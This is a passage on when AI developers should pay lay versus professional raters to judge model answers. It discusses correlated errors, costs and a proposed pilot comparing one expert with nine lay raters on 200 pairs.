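Lay raters are a good investment when their errors are mostly random or when the developer wants to know their reaction. Several ordinary users can judge whether instructions for assembling a shelf are clear, and a carpenter might be worse at this because a carpenter could fill in a missing step without noticing it. In these cases, money is better spent on a wider range of users than on more qualified raters.

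A professional is worth the higher rate when laypeople tend to make the same mistake. They are likely to do so when a fluent answer gives a wrong dose, or when emotional support endorses a user's suspicions. Lay majorities caught only 60% of the endorsements that trained raters had identified. The developer needs professionals mainly to judge pairs of answers where such mistakes are likely, and to write down their reasons so that a cheaper grader can learn from them. When professionals disagree, as they do on disclaimers in mental health, it is worth paying for more than one.

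Local raters remain the natural choice for questions about a community's norms, but low wages in a country are no reason to expect its raters to make good judgments about users elsewhere. A developer needs only a few in-house raters for its house style, so it can afford even xAI's rates. On political questions, raters' expertise and high pay don't determine whose view should prevail, and the developer's instructions may matter more than the choice of raters.

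A developer often won't know in advance whether lay raters' errors are random. It could find out by having one expert and nine lay raters judge the same 200 pairs. At ten pairs an hour, this would cost $4,500 at the wages assumed above. The lay raters' majority vote would match the expert's choice on about 82% of pairs if lay errors were independent, and on about 74% if a fifth of the pairs were misleading. Reading the 40 or 50 pairs where they differed would show which subjects to send to the expert.
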